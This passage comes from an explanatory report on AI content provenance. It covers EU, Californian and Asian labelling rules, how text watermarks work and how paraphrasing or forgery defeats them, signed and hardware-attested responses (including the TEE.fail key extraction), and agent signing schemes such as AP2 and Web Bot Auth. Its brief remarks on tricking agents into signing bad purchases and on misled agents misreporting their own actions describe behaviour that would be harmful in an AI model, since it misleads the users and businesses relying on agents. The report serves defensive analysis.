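Its rules on detectors are much more demanding. Each signatory must provide a free detector for every type of mark it uses. The detector must be open to the public if the public may see the content, although companies can limit checks of text watermarks to experts for now. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and authorities must get free access with no limit on volume. Google's public detector has limits, so the company presumably needs a separate arrangement for these groups.

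The detector must report whether it found metadata or a watermark, which would help a newsroom understand cases where the two disagree. On request, it must also provide a signed copy of the result with a hash of the file and the time of the check. The company must delete the uploaded content immediately afterwards. If the company goes out of business, it must give its own detector to the authorities so that they can still check old files.

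The marks and detectors together must withstand compression, screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning. Companies must also test them against deliberate removal and copying. But the code sets no maximum error rate, and companies can use internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Two companies with very different error rates could therefore both report that they comply.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They could agree on a common way to send files to one another's detectors, run a shared detector, or add a public "signpost" to each file showing which detector to use. With any of these, a fact-checker would not have to try each company's website in turn.

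By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking, up from the 82 that Indicator counted in August. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, but not Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok or xAI. Adobe's absence is surprising because it helped found C2PA, though it may already meet many of the requirements.

The experts who led the code's work on marking described the European rules as "aligned with CAITA's provisions" (CAITA is California's act) in a statement included in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026). That description is fair for hidden marks and free detectors, but less accurate for text, platforms and cameras, where only one of the two laws imposes a duty.

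### Other countries and the remaining gaps

China, South Korea and India also have labeling rules for AI output. Since September 2025, China has required AI services to put hidden marks in a file's metadata, and visible labels on content that might mislead the public. Platforms must check the metadata and label the AI content they find, and the rules ban malicious removal of the marks. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to label generated output and to make the label clear for realistic fakes, but the government promised at least a year without fines. India's rules, in force since February 2026, require services that offer AI tools to add visible labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata to synthetic images, video and audio. The largest social platforms in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, and check the answer.

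The duties compare as follows:

| | Who marks AI output | Who must keep the marks | Who must show them or label the content | Who marks camera photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | AI companies, except for text | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Makers of new devices, from January 2028 |
| EU | AI companies | No general duty, but code signatories promise to keep metadata when their AI edits a file | Organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI text | Nobody |
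| China | AI companies | Everyone, since malicious removal is banned | AI companies and platforms | Nobody |
| South Korea | AI companies | No specific duty | AI companies | Nobody |
| India | Services that offer AI tools, except for text | Services that offer AI tools | Services that offer AI tools, and the largest platforms | Nobody |

Only California has a plan for authentic photos. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the plan as labelling all AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying the labels online. Using "fake" and "real" this way confuses where a picture came from with whether it is true.

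Even in California, a camera's record can disappear before it reaches a platform. The law does not require editing programs without AI features, newspaper websites, or the delivery networks that resize their pictures to preserve it. In the earlier formula, c × s × k, the 2028 rules should raise c and s, the shares of photos from devices that can sign and have signing turned on. The 2027 rules should raise k, the share of records that survive, for photos on platforms. But a newspaper that loses its records while editing would still publish almost no photos with records attached.

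### The detectors that companies provided

After the rules took effect in August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for the detectors that AI companies now had to offer. They chose 13 companies whose traffic exceeded California's original threshold of a million monthly users:

- Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and TikTok
- xAI's Grok
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make video avatars
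- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio

Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of those that did, only one had a detector that correctly identified all the images from its own AI tool. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests.

A detector fell short of a perfect score if it missed a single image, so this result does not show how often the detectors were wrong. The test was also easy, since each company was checking for its own marks. A company that can't reliably recognise its own pictures is unlikely to help a fact-checker much with a cropped copy posted elsewhere. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) reports that Meta described its tool as a "research demo".

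Indicator described the seven missing detectors as an apparent breach of current obligations. In August, any breach would have been mainly of Californian law, because existing generators had until December to meet the EU's marking rule. SB 1000 may since have made compliance easier for some of the seven. A company without its own detector can now link to someone else's, as long as that tool can read the company's marks and users can easily find the link in the generator.

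### The dispute over feasibility

California requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Microsoft researchers objected that this is not technically feasible. They also warned that platforms could end up displaying unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

Legislators accepted part of the first objection. Becker wrote that some marking methods could not yet withstand attacks or even ordinary changes such as compression. The committee's analysis went further, calling watermarking a technology "in its infancy" that common screenshot tools can defeat. The analysis underrates the better invisible watermarks, but it shows legislators knew the requirement was ambitious.

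They kept the wording anyway and relied on a qualification. The 2024 act required permanence only to the extent technically feasible, and SB 1000 applies that limit to the whole duty to include a disclosure. But the law does not specify who decides what is feasible, or whether a company must use the best watermark available or merely a reasonable one. The EU's code has a similar qualification but lists the changes that marks should survive.

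In practice, California's wording favours watermarks over manifests. The law lets the disclosure link to a permanent website that gives the required details, so a watermark could carry just an identifier, much like C2PA's soft binding.

The second objection still seems to apply after the amendments. A platform has to act on provenance data that complies with, or is interoperable with, a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. IPTC's photo metadata, which includes the field that Meta used to mark AI images, appears to qualify, although it has no signature. But AB 2713 requires the platform's display to indicate AI or camera origin "reliably", so a court might decide that an unsigned field isn't enough.

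Legislators didn't name C2PA or require its signatures because provenance technology is still developing and laws shouldn't depend on one method, according to the findings in SB 1000. Becker also worried that AI companies might use marks that platforms couldn't read, as happened when LinkedIn missed the field in Meta's images. SB 1000 therefore requires AI companies to follow, or work with, widely recognised standards. That should reduce mismatches, but it doesn't make an unsigned statement harder to forge.

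### Enforcement up to December 2026

Neither California nor any EU country seems to have announced a lawsuit or fine under these rules by early December 2026. That is unsurprising in the EU, where the deadline for existing generators had passed only days before. California had more time to enforce its rules, but it changed them after two months. SB 1000 also ends any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the amended law allows, such as failing to offer a visible label.

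The amendment kept the duty to provide detectors, so Californian authorities could have acted over the missing ones. They may be giving companies time to adjust, or they may consider the penalties too small to justify a case. The AI Transparency Act could also be challenged in court. According to the committee's analysis, legal proceedings have blocked two other Californian laws, both on election deepfakes. Those laws restricted what people could publish or what platforms could leave online, while the AI Transparency Act requires only disclosure and so may be easier to defend.

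## Attesting AI-generated text and other model output

The EU's marking duty covers text, which California's act leaves out. Several AI companies now hide statistical watermarks in what their models write. These watermarks work best in long, unedited prose and quickly become harder to detect when someone rewrites it. A signature from the provider, or from the chip that ran the model, gives stronger proof but is lost when someone copies the words elsewhere.

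### Why text is harder than pictures

Copying a paragraph from a document into an email leaves behind the file and any manifest in it. A watermark in the wording is copied with the text, but a 150-word paragraph has only about 200 places to hide one, while a photo has millions of pixels. Anyone can also remove the watermark by paraphrasing the text.

One advantage of text is that platforms mostly leave its wording unchanged, whereas they recompress pictures. A copied passage's hash can therefore still match a signature stored elsewhere, provided the software ignores differences in spacing and quotation marks.

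The main approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | What it attests | Who vouches for it | What survives copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata in a document | A signer produced this exact file | The signer | Usually nothing |
| Watermark in the choice of words | A company's model probably chose many of these words | The company that holds the key | The mark, if the passage is long enough |
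| Log of past output | A company's model produced this text, or something similar, earlier | The company | The match, because it depends only on the words |
| Signed response | A named model gave this answer at this time | The company | Nothing, but a stored signature still matches an exact copy |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a genuine chip and gave this answer | The chip's maker | The same as for a signed response |

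*Media Integrity and Authentication* points out that signed metadata suits formats with room for it, such as Office documents and PDFs. For plain text, C2PA's standard encodes the manifest in invisible characters. Someone who copies the whole passage may copy these characters too, but some programs delete them, and a single copied paragraph no longer matches the manifest's hash of the full text.

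In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) suggests attaching metadata to sensitive AI output such as medical documents. That makes sense if the documents stay inside a hospital's own systems, where nobody needs to paste the text into a post and lose the metadata.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random using those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit next. A watermark replaces the random numbers behind each pick with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers can't tell the difference, but anyone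 with the key can recompute the numbers.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, explain a well-known version called Gumbel-max. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability p of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. The method then works like this:

1. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a number R between 0 and 1, say 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey".
2. The software computes R^(1/p) for each candidate, which gives 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.57 for "grey".
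3. It picks the candidate with the higher result, "grey".
4. A detector later recomputes the R of "grey" and adds −ln(1 − 0.8), or 1.61, to the passage's score.

Averaged over all the numbers the key could produce, step 3 picks "overcast" exactly 60% of the time, as the model intended. But the chosen word tends to have a high R. An unmarked token adds 1 to the score on average, and a marked one from a 60/40 choice adds about 1.49. The difference builds up over a passage:

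| | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without a watermark | 20 | 200 |
| Score that only 1% of unmarked passages exceed | 32 | 234 |
| Average marked score if every choice is 60/40 | 30 | 298 |
| Average marked score if every choice is 99/1 | 21 | 210 |

If its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector would miss most marked passages of 20 tokens. It would also miss most marked 200-token passages in which nearly every word is predictable, such as a list of dates. A passage that predictable would need about 2,300 tokens for a 50% chance of detection.

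Editing removes the signal from more tokens than it changes. If the key is combined with the three preceding tokens, a token keeps its signal only if it and those three are all unchanged. Changing 10% of the tokens at random leaves the signal in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of all tokens, and changing 25% leaves it in 32%. In the 200-token example, the average score falls from 298 to 264 with 10% changed and to 231, just below the threshold, with 25% changed.

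### How well the marks survive editing

OpenAI's published results show the same pattern. Its watermark, textGrain, also works through the choice of words. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where word choice is more limited.

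In OpenAI's tests, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, according to press figures cited in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026). Replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to the headline of Rijo's article. A full paraphrase would do more damage than this, but ordinary editing may do less, because people often rewrite some sentences and leave others alone, which spoils fewer runs of neighbouring tokens than the same number of scattered changes.

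Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that heavy editing hides textGrain more easily than Gumbel-max. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n⁻ᵖ still carries the watermark. They measure the model's uncertainty at each token as one minus the probability of the likeliest token, and set this to n⁻ᑫ. Larger values of p mean heavier editing, and larger values of q mean more predictable text. For very long texts, a detector can succeed under these conditions:

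- Gumbel-max: 2p + q < 1
- textGrain, in its basic form: 2p + 2q < 1

If p and q are both 0.3, the sums are 0.9 and 1.2, so only Gumbel-max remains detectable. If q is 0, meaning the text leaves plenty of choice however long it gets, the two conditions are the same. The weakness therefore affects edited text that was already predictable, such as mathematics.

In return for weaker detection, textGrain leaves some real randomness in place, whereas Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a small example that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and can be detected where textGrain can't, so the loss isn't inevitable. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, though Rijo notes that it published no figures for this comparison. OpenAI's result and the proof could both be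 right, because the proof compares textGrain with other watermarks and applies to very long texts.

Meta's TextSeal builds on Gumbel-max and restores variety by switching at random between two keys. In tests by Meta's own researchers, Sander and colleagues, it was easier to detect than SynthID-Text. It could also locate marked passages that made up only a tenth of a longer document, where methods that score the whole document failed. This would help with an essay in which someone pasted two AI-written paragraphs among their own.

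Another problem, Puccetti observes, is that someone can change the meaning of a watermarked text without removing the watermark, and so attribute harmful content to the AI company. If someone changes "safe" to "unsafe" in a long answer about a medicine, the detector will still find the watermark. A signature would expose the change, but using both methods doesn't fully solve the problem, as Puccetti acknowledges, because a forger can easily remove the signature and then edit the watermarked text.

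Outsiders can also forge some watermarks. Hamamoto cites a 2024 study in which Jovanović, Staab and Vechev approximated the secret rule behind a watermark for under $50, well enough to both forge and remove the mark. They studied earlier schemes, so the result may not apply to those that companies use now.

### What the companies mark

Google was first, adding its SynthID-Text watermark to its Gemini models in 2024 and releasing the code. The method chooses tokens through a kind of knockout tournament among candidates, with numbers derived from a key deciding each round. By August 2026 Google was using SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age.

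Anthropic uses a version of the same method with its own key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 has watermarked its text from launch, and Anthropic has added the mark to older models back to Claude Opus 3. On some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the randomness settings. Claude also attaches a C2PA manifest to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. Anyone can check these files with a free tool, but only approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, can check text for the watermark.

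Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 5 October 2026 that it would start marking text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn the mark on for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed marks and false alarms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarks as early technology with "significant limitations".

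OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but held it back. According to Hamamoto, the company worried that translation or rewriting by other models could remove the watermark, and that it could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. Both problems remain. xAI has not signed the EU's code, and Hamamoto found no help page stating that its Grok model marks text, although the EU's marking requirement also applies to companies that don't sign.

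### Proofread and translated text

Many people use AI to polish their own writing. Axios warns in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that a press office could put an AI signature on its own press releases just by having Claude clean up or translate them. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) objects that the EU exempts proofreading and that a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a label.

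Anthropic replies that the watermark affects only words that Claude chooses. When Claude corrects spelling, nearly every word is already settled, much like the 99/1 choices in the example above, so a detector has little to find, though a very long document might still build up a signal. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the text carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original. The customer mentioned earlier was therefore right to expect a mark on translated work, but probably wrong to expect one on most spell-checked work.

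Anthropic acknowledges that its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the detector can't separate the translation from an essay that Claude wrote entirely.

### Whether a watermark makes the writing worse

Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, said that influencing the choice of words harms quality only in very short texts, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). She was replying to critics who argue that any such influence must make the text worse. She said the drafters had discussed a threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens. Little is lost by leaving shorter texts unmarked, because OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of passages even at 200 tokens.

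The critics are right about some methods. One early design, the green-red list, uses the key to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and makes the green ones more likely. This changes what the model writes, and Sander and colleagues class it as distorting the output. Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text preserve each token's probability when averaged over the random numbers, so they don't favour any word overall.

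But that guarantee covers only single tokens. If the same few words recur in an answer, the key produces the same numbers and Gumbel-max tends to make the same choice again, which can lead to repetitive loops. Software can avoid this by skipping the watermark when the words recur.

Tests with readers have found no harm to quality. Google compared ratings on about 20 million live Gemini responses, and Hamamoto gives the change in the thumbs-up rate as 0.01%. Meta's researchers ran 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages and found no perceptible difference in quality. If the comparisons were independent and had no ties, the test would probably have detected a preference of more than about 1.3 percentage points either way. These averages could still hide a small effect on poetry or other writing where every word matters, and each company ran its own test.

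### What a detector's result is worth

At the rates OpenAI reported for 200 tokens, finding the watermark multiplies the odds that OpenAI's watermarked models generated at least part of a text by about 80, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.2. If someone had changed a quarter of the words and the detection rate were 17%, the factors would be 17 and 0.84, so a missing watermark would be almost no evidence that those models weren't used.

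Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 300 words, of which 50 are unedited output with OpenAI's watermark. At a detection rate of 95%, the university would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 950, so about one in six accusations would be false. If the 50 students had each changed a quarter of the words, the university would catch only eight or nine of them, and more than half of its accusations would be false.

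Each company's detector recognises only that company's mark. Puccetti proposes a central service that would first look for signed metadata and then send the text to every participating company. This would save checkers a lot of work, but five detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of texts would together wrongly flag about 5%. The companies could use stricter thresholds to reduce these false alarms, but their detectors would then miss more marked texts.

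None of these detectors covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, unless their makers add a mark. Even then, users can retrain the model or change the software that picks its words, which can remove the mark. Sander and colleagues found, however, that a model trained on text marked with TextSeal picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. This could help Meta notice that someone had copied its model, but a model that never learned from marked text would not carry the trace.

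A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The writer may have used an open-weight model, used ChatGPT outside the EU, or edited the model's output.

### Searching a provider's logs

An AI company could instead store everything its models write and let people search the record. As with a fingerprint, this evidence is kept separately from the text, so nobody can strip it out. An exact copy produces a clear match if the passage is long enough to be distinctive, and a search for similar wording can still find a lightly edited copy.

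The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes official guidance on how AI companies could let search engines index the records of their free models. A reader could then find likely matches for a suspicious passage without a special detector. The matches are "fuzzy" because they suggest a text's origin but don't always prove it.

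Logging a chatbot's output so that text can be checked against it can expose users' private information, because people tell chatbots about their health and their jobs, and the answers often repeat what they said. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines index conversations users had chosen to share, after some personal ones appeared in Google results. A company could keep the log private and say only whether a text matches, but it would still have to store the conversations, or at least fingerprints of them, for years.

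A match also doesn't prove that the AI wrote the text first. If someone asks a model to proofread a letter, the log will contain almost the whole letter as the model's output. The company would need to compare the prompt with the answer to tell who contributed what.

### Signed responses

A customer who gets an answer over HTTPS knows which company sent it but can't prove this to anyone else. The keys that protect the connection are on the customer's computer too, so the customer could have made up the answer. To give customers something they can show to others, the company could sign each response:

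s = Sign_company(H(prompt), H(answer), model, time)

A newspaper that received the answer and the signature could check that nobody had changed a word. A signature works for any output, including one too short to watermark, such as a credit score from a bank's model.

Anthropic already does something similar for a narrower purpose. Its API signs Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic checks the signature when a developer sends the reasoning back. This helps Anthropic detect changes, but the signature isn't a public proof of origin.

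The signature should cover the prompt as well as the answer. Otherwise, someone could ask a model to write a villain's speech for a play and then present the signed speech as the model's own opinion. Even then, a customer could mislead people by asking the same question many times and showing only one of the genuine signed answers. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once.

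Signed responses help people who want to prove where an answer came from, but they don't reveal undisclosed AI writing, because the writer can leave out the signature.

### Hardware that attests to a model run

A signed response also depends on the company's word that it used the model it named. The company could quietly substitute a cheaper one and sign the answer as usual. Hardware attestation replaces part of that trust with evidence from the chip. A typical design works as follows:

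1. The chip's maker puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, it records a hash of the software it loads, which can include the model.
3. The software creates its own signing key, and the chip signs the recorded hash together with the new public key.
4. The software signs each answer with its new key.

A relying party checks the chip's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, described earlier, uses attestation to protect privacy. An iPhone sends data only to servers that can show they run software Apple has published.

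For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the expected hash from the public files. A company that keeps its model secret can only publish the hash. Customers could then confirm that they were using the same model as last month, or the one an auditor had tested, but they would learn nothing else about it. A matching hash also doesn't prove the software is free of flaws, just as Google's secure chip couldn't ensure that the Pixel's signature covered a photo's location.

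Like the owner of a signing camera, the person who controls a server may have a reason to cheat. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel systems and showed that these keys could undermine Nvidia's attestation for AI chips. On AMD systems, they extracted signing keys from software in a protected virtual machine, which is meant to be sealed off from the server's operator. Attestation therefore protects better against remote attackers than against a dishonest operator.

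Even a perfect attestation shows only where an answer came from. If a model generates a citation to a court case that doesn't exist, the chip and the company can both correctly attest that this model generated it. A lawyer who wants to rely on the citation still has to look up the case.

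## Attesting what AI agents do

When an AI agent buys a ticket or changes a booking, the business needs to know more than which model produced the request. By late 2026, companies had published ways to sign agents' web requests, permissions and payments, though few agents used them. A payment company can refuse an unsigned order, so these schemes avoid the worst problem of signed photos. But someone can still trick an agent into signing a bad purchase with a genuine key.

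### Four claims

An agent's attestation can make four different claims:

- **Which agent acted.** A shop may want to know that a request came from OpenAI's agent and not from a program imitating it.
- **For whom it acted.** One company's agent may serve millions of people, and the shop may need to know which customer this is.
- **With what permission.** The customer may have allowed one purchase under $1,000, or only a search.
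- **What it did.** In a dispute, a bank needs to know what the agent ordered and what the shop accepted.

Proving one claim about an agent's action doesn't prove the others. A well-known agent can act for a thief who has taken over a customer's account, and an agent with full permission can order the wrong thing.

### Buying two concert tickets

Of the schemes that companies have published, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, comes closest to covering all four claims. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000, and then leaves the agent to act alone.

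AP2 calls a signed authorisation a "mandate". An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate approves a particular one. The purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits. Ordinary software, with no AI model involved, shows them to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
2. That software signs two open mandates, one for the shop and one for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
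3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs the order.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key.
5. The user's wallet provider checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token. The shop checks the other pair, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
6. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

Suppose the tickets cost $940, and write H for the hash function. In simplified form, the signed records are:

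O₁ = Sign_user(tickets, allowed shops, agent's key)

O₂ = Sign_user(up to $1,000, H(O₁), agent's key)

C = Sign_shop(two tickets, $940)

K₁ = Sign_agent(H(C), H(O₁))

K₂ = Sign_agent(H(C), $940, H(O₂))

Both closed mandates, K₁ and K₂, contain the hash of the shop's order, so nobody can use this payment approval for a different order. If the agent tried to pay $1,100, the wallet provider would compare that amount with the limit in O₂ and refuse. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do these checks, even at a shop that uses its own AI agent.

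The signatures cover the four claims as follows:

| | Which agent | For whom | With what permission | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | Name the agent's key | Show that a user approved | Give the limits | Nothing yet |
| Shop's signed order | – | – | – | What the shop offered |
| Closed mandates | Show that the agent's key signed | Only through the open mandates | Only through the open mandates | What the agent agreed to buy |
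| Receipts | – | – | – | Whether the shop and the processor accepted |

AP2 identifies an agent only by its key and leaves it to other systems to establish who made the agent. In one version of AP2, the user's wallet signs to show the user's approval, using a credential from an outside issuer. In the other, the agent's maker asks the user for consent and then signs on the user's behalf, so the shop has to trust that the maker really asked, even if the maker earns money from purchases.

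The request for seats close to the main stage is the hardest part to enforce. AP2 defines standard limits for things like shops, items, amounts and dates, but not for a position in a venue. The agent could list acceptable ticket types if the shop has already published them. Someone could also define a new kind of limit, but software that doesn't recognise it must treat it as failed, and the shop can then ask the user to come back and approve the order in person. AP2 can therefore reliably prevent the agent from spending too much, but not from buying seats at the back.

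### Signed web requests

The agent has to visit the shop's website before it can buy anything, but many websites try to block automated visitors. Those that allow some usually recognise them by their network address or by a name the program sends, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces these with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), describes the current version.

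The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the website fetches the keys and checks the signature. The signature must cover the address of the site, the address of the keys and an expiry time, but it need not cover the page or the content of the request. Someone who intercepts a signature that covers only the required parts could therefore reuse it for a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours and suggest that agents sign more of each request. Cloudflare, which checks these signatures for its customers, recommends about one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog guide to the standard.

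A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. In one of their examples, a woman's agent uses a browser that runs on another company's servers, and both the agent and the browser sign. The website can verify that the browser passed on a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. Web Bot Auth therefore covers only the first of the four claims. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a card that lists an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect, but operators supply this information themselves.

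The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is behind schedule with Web Bot Auth. Its working group aimed to finish the specifications by April 2026 but accepted Meunier and Major's text as its own draft only on 1 September, according to the IETF's history of the document.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the last public count, examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used browser names and network addresses like those of a person using Chrome. For 21, the index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. More agents may have started signing since then.

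### Visa's scheme for shops

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same kind of web signature and adds information for shops. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents it as a way for merchants to recognise "Visa-approved" agents. In its launch announcement, Visa lists three things an agent can tell a shop:

- that it is a trusted agent and wants to look at or buy a specific product
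- whether the customer already has an account or has dealt with the shop before
- payment details, if the shop's checkout needs them

Visa's signature shows which agent acted and helps show whom it acted for. It seems to be weaker evidence of what the user permitted, because the agent states its own intent, while AP2 gives the shop limits that the user approved. A shop could use both, checking Visa's signature when the agent arrives and AP2's mandates when it pays.

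Visa developed the scheme with Cloudflare. In *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, a Visa executive told VentureBeat that shops could adopt it without writing code. The first version applied only to Visa's own network, but more than 175 million places accept Visa cards, according to the company's *From bot to buyer*.

### Research proposals for agent identity

Researchers had proposed broader systems before these products appeared. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extended the technology behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. These tokens match the first three claims almost exactly. The design isn't limited to shopping, so a user could let an agent read their calendar but not delete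 anything.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with an agent could look up its safety certifications or past incidents, and investigators would know whom to contact. Web Bot Auth is less precise because all of an operator's users may share one key. If one ChatGPT user's agent misbehaves, a website can report the incident to OpenAI or block every user's agent, but it can't use the signature to single out that user.

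Under a more recent proposal, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), agents would send their identity, the user they represent and their intent with every request. A token would link the agent to the user's existing accounts without revealing who the user is. For example, a newspaper could let a subscriber's agent read its articles without learning the subscriber's name. The proposal acknowledges that websites need a way to verify what the agent tells them, since any program can claim to represent a subscriber.

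### Standards bodies

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that FIDO announced two working groups on 28 April 2026, one for authenticating agents and one for payments. Mastercard contributed its Verifiable Intent framework. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, argues that today's payment systems assume a person is at the checkout, and that without a shared standard each company will build its own incompatible system.

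In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible demonstration project. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify agents, limit their authority, audit them and stop people from later denying what their agents did. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. Galluzzo still called the project "planned", so agent developers do not yet have a NIST standard to follow.

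None of this has been tested much in real use. AP2's sample programs simulate payment companies and move no money. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) wanted to test the security of AP2's current version but found no complete public deployment, so they built their own. So there is no public record of how well AP2's mandates work in a real dispute.

### Signed logs of an agent's actions

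AP2's receipts cover purchases, but agents also send emails and delete files. A signed log could record these actions. In a common design, each entry's hash includes the previous one:

h₁ = H(action 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, action 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, action 3)

The agent's operator signs the latest hash. If someone later removes action 2, h₃ no longer matches the log. But the operator can rewrite the whole log and sign it again undetected, unless an outsider has already stored h₃. The operator can also leave an action out from the start, and no check of the hashes would reveal it.

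A record signed by the other party is therefore better evidence than the operator's own log. If the shop signs a receipt for an order of two tickets, the agent's operator can't hide that order. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, because signatures reveal changes but don't prevent them.

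Ordinary software should write the log, because an agent that someone has misled may also misreport its own actions. AP2 similarly requires that the AI model be unable to alter the receipts.

In a dispute about the concert tickets, AP2's records would show the limits, the order and whether the shop accepted it, but not whether the tickets arrived or why the agent chose those seats. To find out why, an investigator would need the web pages and messages the agent read, and storing these for years would create a detailed record of the user's private life. AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep even the mandates and receipts for any set time, so they could be gone by the time a dispute starts, much like the election images that stopped validating after a year.

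*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed activity logs, identifiers and real-time monitoring. It also warned about the effects of these measures on privacy and the concentration of power.

### How agents compare with media

Signed media has five main problems, and agents share some of them:

| Problem with signed media | Signed web requests | Signed payments |
|---|---|---|
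| Platforms lose the record | A server on the way can break the signature, but the website can ask for a new one | The purchase stops |
| Platforms gain little from keeping and showing it | Websites can control automated visitors | Shops and banks can reduce losses |
| Genuine keys sign false records | A harmful agent can sign its requests | A misled agent can sign a bad purchase |
| Validators miss revocations | An old key works until each website updates its copy | Banks can block a payment centrally |
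| People take a valid record as proof of truth | Websites may take a signature as proof of good conduct | Shops may take a valid order as what the user wanted |

### When a signature is missing

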